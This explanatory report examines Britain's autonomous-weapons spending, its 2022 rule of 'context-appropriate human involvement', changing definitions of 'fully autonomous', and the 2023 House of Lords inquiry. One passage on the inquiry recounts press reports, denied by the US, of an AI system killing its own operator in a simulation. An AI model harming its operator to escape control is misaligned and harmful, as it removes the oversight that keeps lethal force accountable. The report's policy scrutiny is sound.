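# Britain's expansion of autonomous weapons and its policy on human involvement in lethal force

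## Background: how weapons come to select targets, and what Britain is buying

An autonomous weapon system can, once a person has activated it, select and attack targets without further human action. Navies have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly for tasks such as shooting down missiles, where people react too slowly. The war in Ukraine has since brought cheap drones that could carry the necessary software into wide use, and Britain has decided to buy a lot of them. The government plans to spend over £5bn on autonomous systems by 2030, and a separate £1.8bn on the Digital Targeting Web, a network that uses AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and hitting it. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. How much involvement this means depends on what people and software each do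 in an attack.

### The targeting cycle

Soldiers use the terms "targeting cycle" and "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to checking the damage. The target might be an artillery battery with four self-propelled guns, hidden under camouflage nets in a wood 20 kilometres behind the front. The guns come out, fire for a few minutes and drive back under the trees, so an attacker has little time to hit them.

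The first step is to find the targets. An analyst watches hours of drone video, while a radar crew traces incoming shells back to where they were fired. Software can search far more imagery than a room full of analysts, flag a warm engine or tracks leading into trees, and compare the location with the radar's estimate and an intercepted radio signal.

The next step is to identify the objects, which could be guns, forestry machines or inflatable decoys, and to find out whether anyone is living in the farmhouse at the edge of the wood. An analyst compares sources and, if there is time, asks for another look. An image classifier produces a label and a score, such as "self-propelled gun, 0.91". The score reflects how well the picture fits patterns in the classifier's training images. It gives no information about the farmhouse unless somebody built the system to look for one.

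Traditionally, a commander with the authority to approve the strike decides whether to attack, often with a legal adviser at hand. She weighs whether the guns are worth a scarce rocket, what else is nearby, and whether to wait until the guns move. Software can put the battery on a ranked list of targets, work out which launcher is in range and has ammunition, estimate the blast, and recommend which launcher should strike the battery. Technically, it could also send the order straight to the launcher unless people build in a pause.

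To carry out the strike, a crew fires a rocket at a set of coordinates, or an operator steers a drone by its camera feed until it hits. With the right software, the drone can fly to the wood, search for a gun, recognise it and dive at it without an operator. Afterwards another drone passes over and an analyst counts the wrecks, perhaps with software that compares pictures from before and after. If any of the guns survived, the cycle starts again.

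Even if a minister promises that a human will take the decision, that decision depends on the earlier steps. The commander may be free to refuse the strike, but everything she knows about the wood came from the finding and identifying steps. If software did both, her decision rests on its output. If it had ranked the wood fortieth instead of second, she would probably never have looked at it.

### In, on and out of the loop

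The usual shorthand for a person's role in an attack is the "loop". With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each attack. The crew of a Reaper, the armed drone that the Royal Air Force flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, chose each target on a screen and released each missile. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun on many Royal Navy ships, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, no person can intervene after activation. An old example is the ordinary sea mine, which explodes when a ship with the right magnetic or acoustic signature passes, even if that ship is a civilian ferry.

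These labels are less distinct in practice. The Phalanx operator has only a few seconds, and a supervisor with no time to understand what is happening is effectively out of the loop. A person in the loop can also have too little time. An officer who approves 80 recommendations an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each and is unlikely to have considered them all carefully.

That officer's software is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons and leaves the decision to a person. In the wood example, a program that puts the battery at the top of a list and suggests a rocket launcher is decision support. A drone that flies to the wood, programmed to attack any self-propelled gun it recognises, is an autonomous weapon. The difference matters because a rule written for autonomous weapons may not cover the ranking program, even though the program and the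 drone can use the same classifier and make the same mistake.

Autonomous weapons are harder to identify when many machines share the work. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, cautioned that the boundaries of autonomy are often unclear, according to an account of an event by UNA-UK, the British association of United Nations supporters. Decisions may be split between software on a drone and data processing on a distant cloud server, so there may be no single component that is an autonomous weapon by itself.

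Britain has no official definition of autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon, much as this section does at its head, as a system that, once switched on, can recognise, choose and attack a target with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. Ministers declined to adopt this or any other definition in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee Report*. They use "fully autonomous weapons" more narrowly, to mean weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon can therefore meet the committee's definition without being what the government calls "fully autonomous".

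### The law on an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever tool is used. The three rules that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain ratified in 1998.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. The guns in the wood and their crews are lawful targets, but the farmhouse is not unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. A gunner who walks out of the trees with his hands up stops being a lawful target at that moment. A person can usually recognise this surrender, which a classifier trained on vehicles cannot detect.

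Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. A family in the farmhouse does not automatically make the strike unlawful, but somebody has to weigh the danger to them against the value of destroying the guns. That value depends on the plan, so it cannot be judged from a picture of the wood alone. Destroying a battery that is shelling the bridge a brigade must cross tonight is worth more than destroying the same battery when it has no ammunition.

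Precautions are duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be what they thought. The last duty still applies after they have decided to attack. If nobody can recall the weapon, they have to take most of the care before launch, by setting a small search area and a short search time and choosing a type of target that civilians do not own.

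When an attack breaks these rules, the state is responsible for what its armed forces did. Courts can also convict individuals of war crimes if they ordered or carried out an unlawful attack with the necessary intent, or if they were commanders who knew, or should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. If a classifier mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher and everyone involved acted in good faith, the state may still owe reparation, but there may be no one to convict, because software cannot be put on trial. Lawyers call this the accountability gap, and they disagree about how far it differs from an accident in which a gun crew misreads a map. As an earlier safeguard, Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they field it.

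### The review and the plan

The plans for the new weapons come from two documents. The first is the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), or SDR, a ten-year blueprint for the armed forces. Three outsiders led the review: Lord Robertson, a former Labour defence secretary and NATO secretary general; Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The reviewers' immediate priorities included a shift towards autonomy and AI in the conventional forces, and they wanted a digital targeting web in 2027.

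The reviewers wrote in their overview that modern military power comes from networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous equipment, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". They did not specify there which decisions they meant, and the phrase covers both steering round a jammer and opening fire. They also warned that Britain's competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards with the new technologies. When an MP raised that warning in the Commons in June 2025, the minister replied, in the exchange that Westminster Brief reproduced, that Britain would adhere to its legal obligations and the values of the society it serves. The reply leaves open which decisions a person will take.

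The second document, the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), or DIP, summarises the main spending choices within a defence budget of £298bn over four years. The government published it on 30 June 2026, having first promised it for autumn 2025. The House of Lords Library (2026) found broad support for the direction of both documents, but recurring doubts about whether the money and the pace of delivery will be enough. In the plan, ministers also promised to publish policy frameworks on the "Responsible Use of AI", which they had not finished when they committed the money.

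The case for autonomy in both documents starts with mass. Britain had over 311,000 regular personnel during the Cold War and has just over 136,000 now, according to the reviewers. *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, the government press release that accompanied the plan, puts Ukraine's drone use at roughly 200,000 a month. If every drone needs its own pilot, the supply of pilots limits the number of drones, and a small force reaches that limit early. The second argument is cost, since cheap weapons can destroy expensive ones or exhaust the stock of missiles that defend them. The third is speed, since an army that takes an hour to fire on a target after radar detects it will hit a position the target has already left.

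Of the reasons for making weapons more autonomous, jamming has the greatest bearing on human control. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links on a huge scale, and a drone that loses contact with its pilot in the last few hundred metres will often miss. One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it, which keeps the pilot in control. Another is software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and flies the final stretch alone. A third is to let the drone find the target too. Only the third takes the choice of target away from the pilot, so the other two weaken the argument that jamming makes full autonomy necessary. However, cables snag and limit range, and lock-on doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target.

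Ministers say over £5bn will go on "autonomous systems" in one part of the plan and on "advanced uncrewed systems" in another, while the press release says the same money pays for a "drone transformation". An uncrewed system is not necessarily autonomous. The purchases include first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies through a video headset and which are no more autonomous than a Reaper. Nearly £2bn, about two-fifths of the total, is for things that are not primarily weapons, although surveillance drones do find targets for weapons. This includes about £1.1bn for hunting sea mines, £310m for long-range Army surveillance, £230m for systems to protect the seabed and £310m for a centre for uncrewed systems in Swindon. The rest of the total includes armed drones to fly beside Apache helicopters, one-way attack drones, uncrewed missile ships and the first steps towards autonomous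 fighter jets. Ministers did not break the total down by how much the systems will decide without a person.

Not all of this money is new, either. A year earlier, ministers had announced more than £4bn for autonomous systems over the parliament in the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, with lasers and other directed energy weapons making up the rest of the £5bn. The two announcements cover overlapping but different periods, so the real increase is hard to calculate, but it appears to be nearer £1bn than £5bn.

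### Who is in charge

The UK government acknowledged in its AI strategy for defence that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Inside the Ministry of Defence, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit handles policy and works with the Defence AI Centre to keep the whole effort coherent. The National Armaments Director's group does most of the buying. The Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon sets common standards and has a lead role on the regulation of autonomy. Taskforce RAID, which the government announced in June 2026 to get AI to the front line quickly, reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Its brief includes AI-enabled drone swarms.

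Britain changed defence secretary twice in the summer of 2026. John Healey, who had received the SDR, resigned in June in protest at the investment plan. The Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial appointment* (2026) named Dan Jarvis as his successor on 11 June and recorded that another minister, Alistair Carns, had also left the government. Louise Sandher-Jones became armed forces minister the next day, according to the UK government's *Ministerial appointments* (2026). Jarvis launched the plan with the prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, and within three weeks both had left their posts. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. He made Wes Streeting defence secretary and Healey chancellor, according to Bir's *New UK leader Burnham unveils Cabinet* (2026). Quinn's *Burnham announces slate of new ministers* (2026) listed Luke Pollard and Lord Coaker as remaining at the Ministry of Defence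 and Jarvis as the new security minister.

Whoever holds these offices, the promise of human involvement has a definite meaning only if one can say, for a given weapon or targeting program, what a person decides, when they decide it, and what they know at the time.

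## The 2022 policy of "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its rule on human involvement in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a short policy paper published in June 2022 alongside its AI strategy. Most of the paper concerns AI in general, from office software to the battlefield. It discusses weapons on only two pages, one near the front and one at the end, in an annex on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the term diplomats use at the UN. Ministers have continued to repeat sentences from those two pages.

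### What the paper requires

The policy's central requirement is "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that can identify, select and attack a target. Officials then said this could mean, for example, "some form of real-time human supervision" or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". They did not list the parameters, but the obvious ones are where the weapon may go, how long it may search and what kind of object it may hit.

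The two examples are joined by "or", so either can be enough. A supervisor must be able to step in but need not approve each strike. If somebody sets suitable limits before launch, nobody has to watch the weapon afterwards or approve the particular strike. A weapon that finds and attacks a target with nobody watching can therefore comply with British policy.

The ministry wrote openly on the same page that it can exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always supervising in real time, and that requiring constant supervision might needlessly limit performance. Its example is a ship whose defences may have to detect and fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than any person can react.

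That example is easy because an incoming missile has nobody aboard and there are usually few bystanders in the open sea. But the permission to rely on preset limits also covers other targets and other places. Suppose an officer sends a drone after the four guns in the wood from the previous section. She gives it an area of three kilometres by two, twenty minutes to search, and permission to attack only self-propelled guns. She has decided what type of target the drone will hit, roughly where, and by when, but not which gun it will hit or whether it should strike just as a family drives up to the farmhouse. She knows only what the analysts knew at launch. This is arguably similar to firing a rocket at coordinates, since nobody can call back the rocket either.

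If a colleague gives the same drone a box of 60 kilometres by 40 and lets it search for six hours, he has set operational parameters too. But his box is 400 times larger, and he can't know much about who is in it. The law on precautions in attack might stop him, but the 2022 paper contains no figure or test he could use to judge whether his involvement was still appropriate.

The ministry used stronger language in the annex, where it called weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable" and argued that their use could not satisfy the basic principles of international humanitarian law. It opposed systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate" involvement "throughout their lifecycle", and promised that human responsibility would always be clear when British forces deploy weapons that contain AI. The word "meaningful" is a concession to the states and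 campaigners who want meaningful human control in law. Because the policy covers the whole "lifecycle", the ministry must think about control from the design stage on, but officials can also count the work of designers, testers and trainers as human involvement in an attack that happens years later.

The paper requires some human involvement, a person who answers for the result, and compliance with the law. It rules out a weapon for which nobody has set limits or accepted responsibility, but it does not exclude any type of weapon, target or setting. Officials explained this by comparison with electricity. They said that planners of a major new system decide what they want it to do and deal with the hazards during design, rather than starting by asking whether electricity can be safe. In their view, limits that the ministry imposed on itself early on would be arbitrary and soon out of date.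 The comparison is weak on the most important point, because electricity does not select targets. The same officials did, though, deny that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and they made teams of people and machines their default approach.

The policy's central sentence covers only weapons that attack, so it does not cover decision-support software, however much an officer relies on the output. The ministry's ethical principles do cover such software, and officials acknowledged in them that programs that sort and filter information for decision-makers can make it unclear who is in control.

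### What "fully autonomous" means

The best-known line in the annex is the assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The scope of that assurance depends on the definition of "fully autonomous", which Britain has changed while keeping the assurance in place.

The older meaning comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual for commanders. Officials noted in it that the definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" mattered because British policy on autonomous weapons depended on them. The manual defined fully autonomous weapons as machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide on a course of action without relying on human oversight. Tom Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, quoted this wording in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission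 to the 2023 House of Lords inquiry, and thought it set a very high and possibly unattainable bar. A drone that hunts for guns, for example, compares camera images with stored patterns. It does not understand that the commander wants the guns gone so that a brigade can cross a bridge, or that it should perhaps leave them alone if the brigade has already crossed.

Under that test, almost no existing or planned weapon is autonomous, so a promise not to build one rules out very little. Christian Enemark, an international relations professor at Southampton, made much the same point in evidence to the same inquiry. He wrote in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* that the British definition seemed to cover only systems under the overall control of some highly sophisticated future AI. The campaign group Article 36 reported in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of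 autonomy, and human control* that officials had acknowledged in the manual that other states defined the term differently. According to Airforce Technology, an earlier Lords committee found that the ambiguity limited Britain's part in international debates.

The ministry has since withdrawn the manual, according to its page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and the 2022 paper does not use the intent test. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK Government used the newer meaning described in the previous section, which depends on human involvement and responsibility.

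The old definition depended on what the machine could understand, which an engineer could in principle have tested. Under the new one, whether the drone in the wood is "fully autonomous" depends on whether the people releasing it set suitable limits. Since the ministry decides which limits are suitable, the assurance now amounts to a promise that Britain will not field weapons that break British policy. That promise is worth having, but it adds nothing to the policy.

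It also leaves plenty of room for weapons that most people would call autonomous. In an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, the government called its position on fully autonomous weapons "clear and unchanged", then explained what it would do "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". The assurance no longer means what it did in 2017, though its wording may be the same. Forces News reported that when a questioner asked the defence minister James Cartlidge in 2023 whether weapons should always be under direct human control, he answered with the sentence about context-appropriate involvement and the assurance, neither of which commits the government to such control.

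Two more British definitions are in use outside weapons policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, keeps much of the old test. It describes an autonomous system as one that can act on "high-level goal-setting" and choose between courses of action. AGORA's copy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), contrasts these systems with automated ones, which only carry out pre-programmed actions. The ministry used a far broader description in February 2026, when it asked industry for views on regulation. techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026) quotes it as covering anything that can sense, decide and act "with some degree of independent decision making".

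Phalanx, the Royal Navy's anti-missile gun, shows why the choice of definition matters. Watts reports that it can track up to six targets at once and that its automatic mode needs no immediate human supervision. For comparison, he cites the definition in the US defence department's Directive 3000.09, which resembles the one the Lords committee later urged ministers to adopt.

| Definition | Does Phalanx in automatic mode count? |
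|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2017: understands higher-level intent | No. The manual classed it as "automated" |
| US directive: once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes |
| JSP 936, 2024: acts on high-level goals and chooses between courses of action | Probably not, since it follows pre-programmed rules |
| British "fully autonomous" weapon, 2024: no context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility | No, as long as the crew decide when to switch it on and answer for what it does |
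| Ministry of Defence call for evidence, 2026: senses, decides and acts with some independence | Probably yes |

Whether Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. A witness at a UK parliamentary hearing proposed one that would include ship defences like Phalanx, systems that protect tanks from incoming rounds, and even mines. Some British weapons do pick their own targets, though someone who hears that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons could reasonably conclude that none do.

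### How the policy reaches a weapons programme

A policy paper affects weapons only when someone turns it into duties for the engineers who design them, the officials who buy them and the officers who use them. The ministry does this through ethical principles, an internal directive, legal reviews and the orders that govern an operation.

The policy's five ethical principles apply to all military AI. "Human-centricity" requires teams to assess the effects on everyone the system touches, including the people it targets. "Responsibility" means that a named person answers for each part of the system and that the means of human control are clear. "Understanding" means that the people who work with a system know enough about it to use it properly. "Bias and harm mitigation" covers unintended harm, and "reliability" covers whether the system works as it should. The strongest passage for weapons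 is under responsibility. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the duty holder, the person formally answerable for the risk, should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its dangers, so in principle one officer could stop a weapon on that ground.

JSP 936, whose first part dates from November 2024, turns the principles into instructions, using "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For every agreed use of a system, the team must set out where context-appropriate human involvement takes place and who is ultimately responsible. If the use changes, the team must review both. For example, a drone cleared to hunt artillery in open country would need a new review before anyone sent it into a town. Teams must also define the conditions the AI is meant for and keep its behaviour within bounds, which "may be geospatial, temporal, or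 functional". The 2022 paper did not name these limits on place, time and task, and under JSP 936 each team still chooses its own.

The directive also sets out who may accept a risk, based on the ethical risk rating given to each use of AI. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay with the part of defence that runs the project, for instance the Army, which can delegate them. AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits special attention, but it goes to the second permanent secretary or ministers only if its risk is rated critical or severe.

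Much therefore depends on the rating, which the UK Ministry of Defence bases on residual risk, the danger that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. This is standard in risk management, but it is awkward here because one of the controls may be a person. A weapon might be safe only if a supervisor stays alert and has time to react. If the team assumes both, the residual risk looks modest, and a more junior body may approve the weapon. The weapon could then get less scrutiny because of the assumption that most needs checking.

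Other parts of the directive are deliberately permissive. Teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Officials described the whole directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. They declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, saying that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. They accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thought it "much more likely" that any given concept could be made to comply. A project team that reads this will probably expect to find a way to comply.

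The directive also sets firmer duties. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The boards that run each part of defence must give the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry also undertook to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

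Outsiders can't see how a team arrives at its risk rating. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), every team that develops or uses AI must carry out an ethics risk assessment, and government scientists had built a toolkit for it that begins with a quick triage. The toolkit belongs to Part 2 of the directive. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams that accompanies a tool made with the same scientists, says Part 2 is not currently available to the public. Part 1, which the Ministry's 2025 report on responsible AI called the principal framework for safe AI in the department, is public. It states who signs off on a severe risk but does not give the criteria for rating a risk as severe.

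New weapons also need the legal review that Article 36 requires. Serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank, carry out the reviews. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, said in September 2022 that their findings feed into the instructions for using each weapon, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In the example of the drone in the wood, the lawyers might clear the drone for use against vehicles in open country but forbid its use in towns. That would limit how far officers can stretch "context-appropriate". But the lawyers assess whether someone can use the weapon lawfully, and the treaties have no rule on how much a person must decide, so a weapon could pass the review with little human involvement in each attack.

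The last layer is the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force. The UK government counts them among its means of holding people accountable for weapons. They can be much stricter than the policy. A commander could forbid any drone to attack without an operator's approval, even if the drone is capable of it and the 2022 paper would allow it. But such an order may last only as long as the operation, and the same commander or the next one could relax it in a harder war without amending the policy.

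### Turning the phrase into something testable

When Baroness Goldie answered in 2022, officials were still working out how to elaborate the concept of context-appropriate human involvement. Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, made one detailed attempt in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The ministry sponsored their research, but they caution that it does not represent present or future policy.

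They draw on work by a NATO research group to divide human control into six elements, each of which a person can have more or less of. The person needs freedom to choose between courses of action, a way to change what the system does, and enough time to do so. She also needs to understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict how it will behave in that environment.

The list is more useful than the usual talk of being in or out of the loop. An officer who approves 80 recommendations an hour is free to refuse any of them but has hardly any time to decide. Another who sends out a drone for six hours can take all day to plan the mission, but he understands little of the situation the drone will meet in its fifth hour. It isn't obvious which of them has more control. This partly supports the ministry's refusal to insist on live supervision, because tight, well-considered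 limits may be worth more than a supervisor with four seconds to react.

Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision will sometimes be impossible, because an enemy may jam the link, the weapon may have to act too fast, or there may be too many machines for the people available. Control in advance may then be the only kind left, but they say it requires planners to foresee the moral and legal contingencies that a supervisor would otherwise have dealt with on the spot. They also warn of "nominal" control, in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, without the time or understanding to change anything.

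The practical part of the paper is a set of model requirements for engineers. One is that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand what is going on, decide and act. The square brackets, which are in the original, mark a phrase that each project has to replace with something measurable and then test, probably with real users in a live or simulated exercise. Another requirement is for enough information to understand the likely situation while the system acts unsupervised. In the wood, that might mean evidence of who uses the farmhouse and the road at that time of day. The officer with the small box and the twenty minutes could perhaps produce that evidence, but her colleague with 2,400 square kilometres and six hours almost certainly could not.

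Once someone has filled in the brackets, a team can test for human involvement, at least for one weapon at a time. People may control each of several AI systems well enough and still lose control of the combination, because the systems affect one another in unplanned ways. This harder problem is left for later work.

### Is the standard too vague?

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign gave their initial reaction on the day the policy was published, in Richard Moyes's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (2022). Moyes runs Article 36 and sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, which, according to the ministry, had no part in making the policy on autonomous weapons. The campaigners welcomed the end of the "higher level command intent" test, which they thought close to science fiction, and were glad that Britain still recognised a line that machines should not cross.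 But Article 36 argued that the new phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the military was in effect telling the public "leave it to us".

The group also noted that the ministry had not mentioned control over how long a weapon operates or over what area. The ministry had also not required users to understand the weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, which will sometimes match the wrong thing. And it had not addressed whether a machine may identify and fire on people, a practice the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to reject.

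Enemark makes the objection more philosophical, arguing that some human involvement may not be enough because it may be an illusion. He considers control meaningful if it covers the selection and attack of targets, if people can exercise it in time, if they don't trust the AI too much, if they can fairly be blamed, and if the designers have built it in. He tests this on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The makers built in limits of time and place, and it attacks only radars. Enemark still denies that it is under meaningful human control, since it apparently can't stop its attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar. Yet somebody has set its operational parameters, which is one of the two examples of human involvement in the 2022 paper. The paper doesn't settle whether the Harpy would meet the British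 standard.

Watts writes that researchers generally can't tell from public information whether a given system is an autonomous weapon, because they can't verify what the operator does before a strike. He asked the ministry to publish more about how people and machines share the work. He also has doubts about live supervision. In a 2021 study of air defence systems, co-published by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, he and Ingvild Bode found that as operators turned from active controllers into passive supervisors, they sometimes lost track of how the system chose its targets. Watts describes the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" as "ambiguous and possibly elastic". That description fits the British standard just as well, because both depend almost entirely on the word "appropriate".

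The government gave its fullest answer in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Ministers argued that no single level of control suits every weapon, because the purpose, surroundings, threat and risk of unintended behaviour vary. A battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than an operation in a crowded city. Ministers described human involvement as the many points in a system's life at which qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit it. These include testing and training before use, setting parameters and monitoring performance during use, and investigations and software updates afterwards.

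The government is right on the narrow point that the appropriate level of human involvement depends on context. A rule that somebody must approve every shot would make Phalanx useless against a fast missile, yet the same rule might still be too weak for an officer who approves strikes on a city every 45 seconds. Boardman and McNeish conclude that no single approach will suit all applications. Enemark agrees that control can vary. He would let some systems attack unless a person objects, require a person's approval for others, and keep AI out of target selection entirely where the danger is greatest. Britain is not unusually vague either. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the British, American and NATO formulas "siblings". A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that Britain was something of an outlier on definitions, but thought that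 its phrase might catch on.

But the critics asked which factors count and what the minimum level of control is for a given kind of weapon in a given kind of place, not for one level of control everywhere. Such limits can vary with context and still be known in advance. The government has supplied much of the list of factors, in its reply to the Lords and in JSP 936, but it has not published the limits. Allowing more autonomy at sea than in a city is sensible, but an officer can't tell from that ranking whether six hours is too long or 2,400 square kilometres too large.

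Counting human involvement across a weapon's whole life makes this worse. Testing and training are necessary, and nobody can control a weapon that hasn't been tested properly. But they can't replace a judgement about a particular attack, because the engineer who tested the drone two years ago knew nothing about the farmhouse. If officials may add up human involvement from every stage, almost any weapon will seem to have a lot of it, including one that gets very little human attention on the day of the attack.

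The law, legal reviews and the named duty holder all limit what "context-appropriate human involvement" can mean, so critics overstate their case when they write that it could mean almost anything. Since 2024, project teams have also had to record where the involvement takes place. People inside the ministry can check these records, but they generally want the weapon to succeed, and the public and most of Parliament have to take the result on trust.

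Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. An enemy who knew the search time and target profile of a British drone could hide from it or build a decoy. But the ministry could state broad limits, such as whether a British weapon may ever search for people with nobody watching, or search for vehicles in a town, without revealing how the weapon works. It answered neither question in the 2022 paper.

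## The House of Lords inquiry of 2023 and the government's reply

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 pressing the ministry for firmer answers about weapons that choose their own targets. Peers had complained about the official language for years, and in 2018 an earlier committee on AI had urged Britain to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons close to the one other countries used. It warned, as Army Technology reported, that Britain could otherwise end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". That committee also had to cover hospitals and transport. Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, told Parliament in May 2022 that its members had lacked the capacity to examine weapons and had thought the subject deserved its own inquiry, according to Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022).

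### How the committee worked

The House set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, Computer Weekly reported. Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. The idea came from Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had led the 2018 inquiry. The other members included the Bishop of Coventry, Lord Browne and Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) placed all the members at "the core of the UK's political and security establishment". Their standing makes it hard to dismiss the committee's criticisms of the ministry as pacifism.

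Hearings began in March. According to Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023), 35 people gave evidence in person and nearly 70 written submissions were received. The witnesses included lawyers, officers, campaigners and academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. According to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023), committee members also visited Scotland, Cambridge and the military headquarters at Northwood that runs overseas operations.

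Lord Houghton said afterwards that witnesses disagreed so widely about risks and timescales that members of the inquiry never quite stopped fearing they had missed "some killer fact" (Hansard, 2024). Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, recalled that they had asked the United States about press reports of an AI system that killed its own operator in a simulation. The Americans told them it had never happened, which Hamilton said "might be true—who knows?"

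The committee published *Proceed with Caution*, which has 36 conclusions and recommendations, on 1 December 2023. In its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee wrote that the ministry had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons, which it thought might bring speed, accuracy and fewer casualties. It told ministers to compare them with the fallible people and older weapons they would replace.

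The government replied on 21 February 2024, according to *Building a smarter smartbomb* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024), almost three weeks after its two-month deadline. Ministers wrote that the committee's advice to "proceed with caution" mirrored what they were already doing. They accepted much of what the committee asked for, but refused its requests on the definition of autonomous weapons, a treaty and nuclear weapons. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* nonetheless thought the reply merely confirmed a course the ministry had already chosen.

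### The dispute over a definition

The committee wanted the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". It defined a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force unaided. A "partially" autonomous weapon has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in functions such as identifying, classifying or intercepting a target.

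Members argued that Britain could not make meaningful policy on autonomous weapons, or take a full part in international talks about them, while it refused to define them. Other states had defined them in flexible wording that did not depend on any particular technology. Several witnesses had argued for a clearer definition. Russell told members that the lack of precision was creating damaging ambiguity between governments, and Taddeo said it let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without ever calling them that. Watts wanted a British definition aligned with the American one. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Enemark sensed "a palpable, discernible awkwardness" in the government about the term "autonomous weapons systems", and thought officials would rather have a policy on "AI-enabled" weapons.

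The ministry had told the inquiry that the relevant terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder negotiations. Lord Browne compared making policy on this basis to tailoring a suit for a man whose measurements are secret, and called the dispute "somewhat Kafkaesque".

Ministers were franker in their reply, writing that participants in the international debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new treaty banning certain weapons, which they called "a threat to UK Defence interests". They also objected that the committee's wording describes what a machine could do at one stage of its life and ignores the controls people put on it. A ban might then cover a weapon for its "underlying system potential" even if it never acts alone in practice. Ministers expected hostile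 states to use the treaty to restrain Britain while continuing with their own weapons. They saw little to gain in return because, in their view, international humanitarian law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.

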